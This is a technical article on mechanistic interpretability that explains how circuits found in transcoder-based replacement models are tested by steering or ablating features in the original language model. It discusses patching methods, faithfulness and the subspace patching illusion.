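# Testing Replacement-Model Circuits by Intervening on the Original Network

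## What is a replacement model, and why must its circuits be tested in the original network?

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have replaced some of the hard-to-interpret parts with more readable approximations. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, researchers use such copies of language models to trace how particular internal signals lead to a particular next word. The result is a circuit, a diagram of parts and the influences between them. This diagram describes the copy, and the original network may not work the same way. To find out, researchers change something inside the original network and check whether the effects match the diagram.

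Some background on the networks comes first. Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding that depends only on the token and its position, and then passes through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in proportions that make up the attention pattern. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and passes its vector through a large bank of simple nonlinear units, or neurons. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, with the token index left out, one layer computes

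$$x_{mid} = x_{pre} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{pre}), \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + \text{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of all earlier components' outputs. This lets us ask how much each one contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

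### Features, SAEs and transcoders

An MLP is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a dictionary, a long list of directions called features. Each feature has an activation, a number that is zero on most tokens, and only a few features are active on any given token. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so a label like "Texas" is an interpretation of those examples and can be wrong.

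A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features. It gives an inventory of what the activations contain at one place. It does not explain how an MLP got from one set of activations to the next, because the route from a feature before the MLP to a feature after it runs through a great many neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. A transcoder has the same form and a different target: it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues define it as

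$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. They train it to minimize the squared error against the real MLP output plus a penalty on the total activation $z$, which keeps most features silent. Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Readability does not seem to suffer. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 for the SAE.

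In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) describes the change from SAEs to transcoders as more radical than he realized at the time. An SAE models a representation, so if its features are readable and reconstruct the activations, they are a valid account of what the activations contain. A transcoder models a computation, and it can produce the right output by a different method from the original network's.

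A per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes only to the layer whose MLP it imitates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper behind most of the work on these circuits, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output,

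$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. A PLT keeps only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. All layers of the CLT train together to minimize the summed reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

The cross-layer design is attractive because it produces shorter diagrams. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The CLT collapsed the whole path into features at layer 1. However, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT has a different causal structure from the network it imitates. They also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, an interaction that the CLT graph leaves out.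 If the original model works that way too, the shorter diagram misrepresents the model.

### Two replacement models

Researchers get a replacement model from a trained CLT by running the network and replacing every MLP output with $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. Attention works normally. Errors accumulate because each layer's features are computed from a residual stream distorted by earlier approximations, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

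Ameisen and colleagues built CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%. When the 10-million-feature CLT replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts.

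Ameisen and colleagues measured that 50% only on prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), omits this restriction and gives the figure as a rate over prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection. Excluding high-confidence prompts probably lowers the figure, and excluding the original's mistakes may raise it, so the rate on ordinary text is hard to estimate. Either way, a replacement model that picks a different top token half the time on this set is a poor basis for claims about the original.

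Reconstruction error and output agreement can also rank replacements differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active of a model's own neurons and trained a single linear map to correct the result. This crude replacement reconstructed the MLP outputs much worse than transcoders did, but it matched the original model's next-token probabilities better by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They infer that some of what transcoders capture has no effect on the model's behaviour. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the parts that matter to that behaviour.

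Because the plain replacement model drifts from the original, researchers draw circuits from a local replacement model, which they build for one prompt at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) do this with PLTs for the open Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They first replace the MLPs with the PLTs. Then they run the original model on the prompt, record the error $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. Finally, they freeze the attention patterns and the denominators used to rescale activations at their values from that run. On this prompt, every activation and logit now equals the original's exactly.

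The match is exact by construction, because adding the error term $y - \hat{y}$ to $\hat{y}$ gives $y$ whatever $\hat{y}$ is. A dictionary that always output zero would also give an exact match, with the error terms supplying all of $y$.

### The attribution graph

What the local replacement model does offer is simple arithmetic. With attention and rescaling frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds of the features themselves, and the input to each feature is a plain sum. An attribution graph lays out that sum for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which stand for the part of the computation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

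$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. In the simplest case, two PLT features on the same token, the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder direction with the target's encoder direction, as Dunefsky and colleagues derived it. In general it also sums over the routes through the frozen attention heads and, for a CLT, over all the layers the source writes to before the target reads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

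Raw graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They also group features that play the same role on a prompt by hand into "supernodes", which they treat as single units. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. They combine the three into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt.

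Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens along paths free of error nodes. Completeness is a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for the inputs that features do account for. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37, while their completeness was nearly equal (0.80 and 0.78). Open tools have since reached similar scores on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness around 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But average scores hide failures on individual prompts. When someone scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were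 error nodes, and nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

A toy example of the arithmetic has three features in successive layers, A, B and C, and an output token X, with every threshold at zero.

| Node | From the previous node | From elsewhere | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 4 |
| B | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| X's logit | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | not counted | 3 from C |

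The edges have weights 2, 1.2 and 3. "Elsewhere" covers other features, embeddings and error nodes. A accounts for 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2 of the 3 units that C adds to X's logit. If the graph is read as a causal account, it therefore predicts what would happen without A, a case nobody has run yet. B would fall to 1, C to 1.2, and C's contribution to X to 1.8.

### Agreement on one prompt and a shared mechanism

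Now suppose the original model differs only in what causes the MLP in B's layer to write. The MLP still writes the right amount along B's decoder direction, but in response to some signal other than A that happens to be present on this prompt. The table stays the same, but removing A from this network leaves C at 2 and its contribution to X at 3. We can't tell the two networks apart from the table alone because it records values at a single point. Similarly, $x$ and $x^2$ are equal at $x = 1$ but differ at $x = 2$.

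Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near a chosen point and becomes less accurate farther away. This comparison seems slightly too favorable, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the function's value and its slope at that point, while the error constants guarantee only the value. The local replacement model's response to even a tiny change depends on the transcoder's slopes, which can differ from the MLP's.

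Olah built a small example in which a transcoder gives roughly the right output by a different mechanism from the network it imitates. The network takes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. He trained the transcoder on the network's inputs and outputs, with 5% of the data being the same input, 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes this whole pattern and produces the whole answer. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. The output on the repeated input is about right, but when its first coordinate is changed slightly, the extra feature moves all three outputs together, while in the real network only the first one moves. Olah presents the note as preliminary. He also points out that a transcoder's mechanism is constrained because it has to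 match the network after every layer, much as two sorting programs that agree on the contents of memory after each step are probably the same program. The Copenhagen example suggests that this constraint is looser for a CLT, whose early features can write directly into later layers.

There is evidence of the same problem in real language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, most of the match came from features that closely track a single neuron of the original. The remaining features matched poorly and varied more between training runs. Transcoder features pick out specific two-word phrases that single neurons almost never isolate, so the remaining features are not noise, but it is much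 less clear that they correspond to steps the MLP takes.

Two accounts of how a model does addition can look very different. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show lookup-table features, each responding to certain combinations of inputs. The researchers take this difference as a sign that transcoders can break up geometric structure while still matching the outputs on each prompt.

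The property in doubt is mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement model and the original model respond alike to the same perturbation. It can be high for one path in a graph and low for another, and neither reconstruction error nor top-token agreement measures it. It has to be measured in the original model, because removing A inside the local replacement model would return 1.8 every time, by the same arithmetic that produced the graph.

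The best-known test of this kind uses a prompt that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph for this prompt has a Texas feature active on the way to the answer. When researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features belong to the transcoder, but the changed answer is the original model's output. The result is evidence about the original model because that model could have kept answering "Austin".

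## How is a feature steered or ablated in the original network?

Researchers intervene on a feature by changing how much of its decoder direction the original network writes into the residual stream, then running the rest of the network. The transcoder is used only to measure the feature's activation and provide the decoder direction. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, and steering sets its activation to another value.

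For a PLT feature, which writes to a single layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Apply the feature's encoder to the MLP's input at the chosen token. This gives the feature's normal activation, $a$.
3. Choose a new value, $a'$.
4. Run the model again and add $(a' - a)$ times the feature's decoder direction $d$ to the real MLP's output at that token.
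5. Let the later layers compute from the changed residual stream.
6. Record the output probabilities, and apply the encoders of later features to see how far their activations have moved. These encoders only take measurements and do not affect the run.

With $y$ for the MLP's normal output, step 4 is

$$y' = y + (a' - a)\,d$$

Ameisen and colleagues describe the same operation as injecting a feature's modified decoding in place of the original reconstruction. The real output $y$ is the reconstruction $\hat{y}$ plus the error $y - \hat{y}$. Changing one feature's activation from $a$ to $a'$ changes the reconstruction to $\hat{y} + (a' - a)\,d$, and adding the unchanged error gives the formula above. The other features' contributions cancel out, so a poor reconstruction does not disturb the run. However, if some of the network's information about Texas is in the error term, ablating the Texas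 feature leaves that information in place.

In the toy example from the previous section, ablating feature A adds $-4d$, and the original model's layers then determine whether C's contribution to X's logit falls as the graph implies.

### The new value

| Choice | New value | Change added to the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-a\,d$ |
| Mean ablation | average $\bar{a}$ over some set of prompts | $(\bar{a} - a)\,d$ |
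| Steering factor $-1$ | $-a$ | $-2a\,d$ |
| Steering factor $M$ | $Ma$ | $(M - 1)\,a\,d$ |
| Value swapped in from another prompt | $b$ | $(b - a)\,d$ |

Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same when the mean is over ordinary text, because a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens and its mean activation is close to zero. They differ when the mean is over similar prompts. For example, if a feature for "in an acronym" is equally active on a hundred acronym prompts, its mean over those prompts equals its normal value, so mean ablation doesn't change it, while zero ablation removes it.

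A negative factor reverses a feature's contribution rather than just removing it. Transcoder features are never negative in normal operation, so a factor of $-1$ pushes the network into a state that the feature could not produce by itself. Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative factors to change the model's prediction at all, which they attribute to interventions capturing only part of the mechanism.

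Replacing a feature's activation with its value from another prompt can test a more specific prediction than zeroing it can, because we can check whether the output changes toward the other prompt's answer. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models store and retrieve facts for AI agents, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) copied the activations of ten late-layer features in Qwen-3 8B from one prompt into an unrelated one. This changed the top prediction in 110 of 200 cases, while copying control features in the same layers had no such effect. However, the new prediction was never the answer to the prompt that supplied the activations. The features therefore affect the answer without containing it, which zeroing them would not have revealed.

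The choice of value had already affected results for an older kind of circuit, made of attention heads instead of features. Researchers tested these circuits by ablating everything outside them and measuring how much of the model's performance survived. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that small changes in the ablation method could greatly change the scores. The best-known of these circuits picks the right name to end a sentence. For example, if Mary and John are at a store and John hands someone a bottle of milk, the missing name should be "Mary". The circuit's discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They had ablated whole heads, although they described the circuit as a set of connections between heads. Ablating the connections gave an average close to 150%, meaning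 the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. For a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, the score dropped to zero when the ablation used values from other individual prompts instead of averages. A value from another athlete's prompt can push the model toward the wrong sport, whereas an average mostly erases information.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. Under zero ablation, the milk circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that behavior, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Neither method is wrong, but it makes little sense to compare their scores. The same caution seems right for features, since the acronym feature above can look essential or irrelevant depending on which average is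 used.

### How much to change, and for how long

A dictionary often contains several features with nearly the same role, and ablating one may have little effect because the others still perform that role. Researchers therefore usually group related features by hand into a supernode and change every member at once. This gives a clearer effect but can't show which members produced it, and any mistakes in the grouping also affect the result.

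A node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular token, so a test of the graph should change the feature at that token. Other interventions change a feature throughout the text. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *circuit-tracer*, a paper that introduces an open-source library for finding and testing these circuits. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they changed the Texas features only at the "Dallas" token. For the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", they set the Spanish features to $-2$ times their value at every token except the marker that opens the text, and continued to do so as the model (Gemma-2 2B) wrote its continuation. The normal continuation mentioned "baloncesto en la NBA", and the steered one was "basket for the Boston Celtics".

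Results over a whole generation are striking but harder to interpret, because the graph explains only one next-token prediction. Once the intervention has changed that token, later predictions also depend on the altered text, and a few English words are enough to make more English likely. The first changed token is therefore evidence about the graph, while later tokens mainly show whether the features are useful for controlling the model.

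Attention patterns can be held at their saved values or left to change. Ameisen and colleagues hold them fixed because their graphs leave out any influence a feature has by changing where the model attends. This limits the test to effects the graph is meant to cover, but it also makes the graph's direct edges almost certain to pass. If the patterns can change, the run is closer to what the model would really do, but a mismatch could come from an attention effect that the graph leaves out.

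### Cross-layer features

A CLT feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, so step 4 has to cover several layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding $(a' - a)$ times the feature's decoder direction for each of those layers as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 2 units along some direction into the MLP output of layer 2 and 1 unit into the MLP output of layer 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP writes its unit only because it reads the 2 units from layer 2. Ablating the feature should therefore remove 3 units in total.

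| Method | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Subtract at each layer as the model runs | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Fix both outputs in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix layer 2 only and let layer 3 respond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, layer 3 has already dropped from 1 to 0 in response to the change in layer 2. Subtracting the decoder's unit as well takes it to −1. Over many layers the excess can grow large. A single PLT feature doesn't have this problem because it writes only once. A supernode of PLT features in different layers can still have it if changes to the earlier features have already altered the later features' activations, but the changes to the later features are calculated from the old values.

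Constrained patching, the method Ameisen and colleagues use for most of their tests, avoids double counting by working out the altered MLP outputs in advance. They choose a last layer $m$, and for a feature in layer $k$ they set

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,d^{\,k \to \ell} \quad \text{for } k \le \ell \le m$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the saved output and $d^{\,k \to \ell}$ is the decoder direction for layer $\ell$. They clamp the MLP outputs to these values, meaning that the MLPs inside the range can't respond to the intervention. Above layer $m$, the original MLPs run normally on the altered residual stream.

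The third and fourth rows of the table show constrained patching with $m = 3$ and $m = 2$, respectively. The totals agree, but only the fourth row tests anything about layer 3, because the intervention imposes the zero there when $m = 3$. With $m = 2$, the MLP in layer 3 would still write its unit if the signal it responds to came from somewhere else.

The range is therefore a compromise, and no single run gives the feature's entire effect. A short range leaves more of the original model free to respond, but the feature's writes to layers above $m$ stay in place unless the MLPs there stop producing them without being overwritten. Lengthening the range removes more of the feature but also overwrites more of its downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature in layer 1 and a range that ends at layer 5. The intervention changes features in layer 3, but their effects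 through the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 are partly or wholly lost because those MLPs' outputs are already set. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every MLP output in the model and leave nothing to test.

Iterative patching captures indirect effects inside the range by letting a change to one feature spread through others. After changing a feature in layer 1, researchers recompute the features that read from the affected layers, including ones that were inactive before, and use the new values to compute the next layer's output. They repeat this through the end of the range, then put the resulting residual stream back into the original model. Each round of encoding and decoding adds errors, which accumulate.

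The replacement model's features compute the knock-on effects inside the range, so these effects show what would happen if those features were the real mechanism, which is the assumption being tested. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better suited to validating graphs because it is simpler and limits indirect effects.

### The acronym prompt

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and its graph for this prompt shows how a graph can be turned into a list of interventions. The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word excite features for writing its first letter in the right position: "say D_" for "Digital", "say _A" for "Analytics", and a similar group for the final G. These feed a "say DAG" feature and the output. The paths for D and A also combine in a "say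 DA_" supernode. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output through attention heads alone.

Ameisen and colleagues set one supernode at a time to $-1$ times its value and measured the total activation of the others as a fraction of normal. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its letter. "Say DA_" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as it should if it combines the two. For each supernode, they chose the end layer that suppressed the output most. The sizes of the drops are therefore best cases, and are less informative than which supernodes fall together.

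Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at a strength of $-1$ barely changed the output. The researchers point out that "say _A" contains only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and acts mostly through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" at $-5$ did have an effect. This fits the graph, but an effect found by increasing the strength after a weak result is less convincing than one found at a strength chosen beforehand.

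The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, but they can't test this with their interventions, which freeze those patterns.

A second experiment tests the depth at which the "Analytics" features act. According to the graph, they influence "DAG" mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and above. The researchers steered each "Analytics" feature negatively over a range of layers that always started at layer 1, and moved the end of the range to later and later layers. They expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink toward the final layer.

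Both parts of this prediction follow from how constrained patching works. Extending the range through the early layers removes more of what the "Analytics" features write, so the effect grows until little that matters is left to remove. Once the range includes layers 13 and above, patching also clamps the MLP outputs of the "say" features, so they can no longer pass the change on. If the effect kept growing past layer 13, that would suggest that "Analytics" reaches the output by some other route, for instance by writing to it directly from late layers. The sweep is a stricter test than a single suppression because it tests the graph's prediction for the shape of the curve as well as the direction of the change.

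### Which network produces the result

"We ablated the feature" can describe a run in either the original model or the replacement model, depending on whether the original MLPs or the transcoders compute the layers after the change. The output is evidence about whichever model was run.

Software names can hide the difference between the original network and the replacement model. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna and colleagues bundle a language model and its transcoders into one object named ReplacementModel, and users run interventions through it. Each intervention is a list of entries of the form (layer, position, feature, new value). For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5 at position 3. The intervention function returns the new logits and transcoder activations, so users can check both the output and the intermediate steps. It works on any text, with or without a graph.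 According to the package page, users of Gemma-2 2B can also steer features without code by using the "Steer" button on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.

The circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so a report that names only the library doesn't tell readers which method was used. For the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. They multiplied the Texas features by $-4$ and set the California features to 10 times their original value. That value presumably came from a matching prompt about Oakland, since any multiple of an inactive feature is still zero. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. They chose a late range so that all the chosen features would have an effect, because a CLT feature in layer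 20 writes nothing to layer 16. However, this left only the last few layers of the original model free to respond, so the result supports the final steps from state to capital more directly than the earlier ones.

Mao and colleagues are less clear about which network they tested. They traced circuits for three operations of a memory system: extracting a fact (Write), deciding whether to update the store (Manage), and answering from it (Read). In an appendix, they explain that one tests a feature by adding the decoded difference between its new and old activations to the MLP's output during the forward pass. This is the formula at the start of this section, and it describes a test of the original model. But later in the appendix, they define their causal tests as interventions "on the replacement model", in which they set features to zero or multiply them, freeze attention, and run a single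 forward pass.

The second description may only refer to circuit-tracer's ReplacementModel object, since Mao and colleagues cite that library for their circuit tracing. If it is meant literally, the main results may not show how the original network behaves. For Qwen-3 4B, zeroing the ten main Write features changed the probability of the model's top token by 0.697 more than zeroing random features from the same layers. This large effect could be a property of Qwen-3 4B or of the transcoders trained to imitate it.

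Mao and colleagues report that their replacement models choose the same top token as the originals on 97% to 99% of prompts, far above the 50% for the 18-layer model, though the prompts were very different. They measured this agreement with every feature at its normal value, so it doesn't show that the two networks still agree after ten features are set to zero. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether the original MLPs or the transcoders computed the layers after the ablation.

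## Which claims can an intervention refute, and which pass by construction?

An intervention tests a graph only if the result could have contradicted it, which is mostly not the case for direct edges between features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when they freeze attention patterns, steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm these edges.

### Direct edges

The toy chain from A to B to C to token X shows why. The edge from A to B has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2, where 0.5 is the dot product of A's decoder direction with B's encoder direction. Ablating A removes 4 times its decoder direction from the residual stream, so the reading from B's encoder falls by 2. The fall equals the edge weight because both are the same product, and the original model's MLPs play no part in producing it.

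The two original models from the earlier comparison differ in whether the MLP in B's layer responds to A or to another signal.

| Quantity | Normal run | A ablated, MLP responds to A | A ablated, MLP responds to another signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's activation, as its encoder reads it | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Amount the real MLP writes along B's decoder direction | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C's activation | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
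| C's contribution to X's logit | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

The first row is the same for both models. In the last column, only the reading of B has changed, which makes B look suppressed even though the MLP is still writing its 3 units. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the result for B is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where B's encoder reads, because constrained patching has fixed every MLP output up to that point. With a shorter range, any free MLPs between A and B can add to the change or offset it, so the result is only nearly guaranteed.

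The experiment tests only the downstream effects on C and on the output, and even these can be partly guaranteed by construction. Suppose that 0.5 of the 0.8 units that C receives "from elsewhere" come from A through a direct edge. Ablating A would then lower C to 0.7 in the model that works as the graph describes, and to 1.5 in the other model. C falls either way, so only the size of the drop distinguishes the two models. This matters because Ameisen and colleagues usually steer whole supernodes and check the direction of the effects, not their size.

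In the acronym experiment, suppressing the "Digital" features lowers "say D_", but most of that result follows arithmetically from a direct edge. The drops in "say DA_" and in the probability of "DAG" are more informative, although part of the drop in "DAG" also comes through direct edges to the output and is nearly guaranteed by construction. A stricter analysis would subtract the direct edges' contribution from each measured change and compare the remainder with the effect predicted by the indirect paths.

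Researchers could also check the second row of the table by recording the real MLP's output in B's layer with and without A, to see whether removing A reduces the output along B's decoder direction by about 2 units. This would test the edge where the original network and the transcoder might differ, before later layers can affect the result.

### From moving the output to using the feature

Many reports of steering rely on a simpler kind of evidence, a change in the output. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

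1. On this prompt, the graph contains a feature F that promotes token X.
2. Steering F in the original model changes the probability of X in the predicted direction.
3. Therefore, the original model uses F to produce X on this prompt.

The conclusion depends on several premises that steering doesn't establish. The original MLP must have written F's decoder direction on this prompt, in about the amount the transcoder estimates. Later layers must respond to that normal amount as they do to the steered amount. The effect must travel along the path in the graph, since another route could produce the same output. If the claim includes where F comes from, F must also have been active because of the causes shown in the graph.

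A feature in the last layer shows how easily the first two steps can hold without the third. The model computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a vector for that token, its unembedding $u_X$. Leaving aside the final rescaling, changing a last-layer feature from $a$ to $a'$ changes the logit by

$$\Delta \text{logit}_X = (a' - a)\, d \cdot u_X$$

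If the feature's decoder direction $d$ points along $u_X$, raising the feature raises X's logit. For example, if $d \cdot u_X$ is 1.5 and we raise the feature from 0 to 4, X's logit goes up by 6, which multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by about 400. This calculation doesn't involve the prompt or the earlier layers, so we would get the same increase if the network had reached its answer in a different way or had been about to give a different answer.

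Steering a feature can also be a partly circular test of its label. Ameisen and colleagues label features partly by their logit effects, meaning the tokens a feature directly promotes or suppresses. If researchers call a feature "say Sacramento" because its decoder direction promotes "Sacramento", then steering it and getting "Sacramento" mostly repeats the labelling procedure.

A feature further from the output makes for a better test because the original layers have to process the change. However, switching on an inactive feature only tests what it can cause, not what it does cause on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues often set such features well above their typical activation range, so the intervention may produce a signal that the network rarely or never receives in ordinary use.

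Their data on virtual weights suggest that many potential influences go unused. They measured the connections of 1,000 features from addition prompts and checked about 150 million tokens of text for places where both features in a pair were active. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They attribute such connections to interference, which arises because millions of features share the residual stream. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some of these pairs may be active together in text outside the sample. But steering the first feature of such a pair would raise the second one's reading, which would appear to confirm a connection that the network may never use.

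Ablating an active feature is closer to a test of what it does cause, since the aim is to see what would have happened without it on this prompt. But the activation being removed is the transcoder's estimate. Suppose the transcoder assigns a feature an activation of 4, but the real MLP wrote only 1 unit along the feature's decoder direction, and the error term accounts for the other −3. Ablating the feature then subtracts 4 units from an output that contained 1, leaving −3. The model's output might change because later layers respond to this reversed signal, which was absent from the original run. Measuring the real MLP output along the decoder direction before ablating would at least reveal the worst cases, though overlap with other features makes the measurement approximate.

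### The subspace illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that an intervention can give the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They studied subspace activation patching, which replaces an activation vector's component along some direction $v$ with its value from another prompt and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

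Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal passes through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is always zero on real inputs but would affect the output if changed.

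If we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit $h_1$ and adds half of it to the dormant unit $h_2$. This changes the output by setting $h_2$ to 2, a value no real input could produce.

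Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. To choose the right name, the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had traced this signal to attention heads and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP's hidden neurons with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as desired when patched. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% meant that the model had no preference on average, and a larger reduction meant that it preferred the wrong name.

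| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, while replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. The disconnected part has no effect on its own, but most of the MLP direction's effect disappears without it. Many such directions can exist because the MLP's output weights map 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. The residual stream direction works almost as well without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues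 regard it as a faithful representation of the signal.

Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing, where researchers change a small part of a model's weights to make it state a different fact. Others had found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the original fact. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit can succeed by opening a dormant pathway, which would explain why a successful edit is such weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

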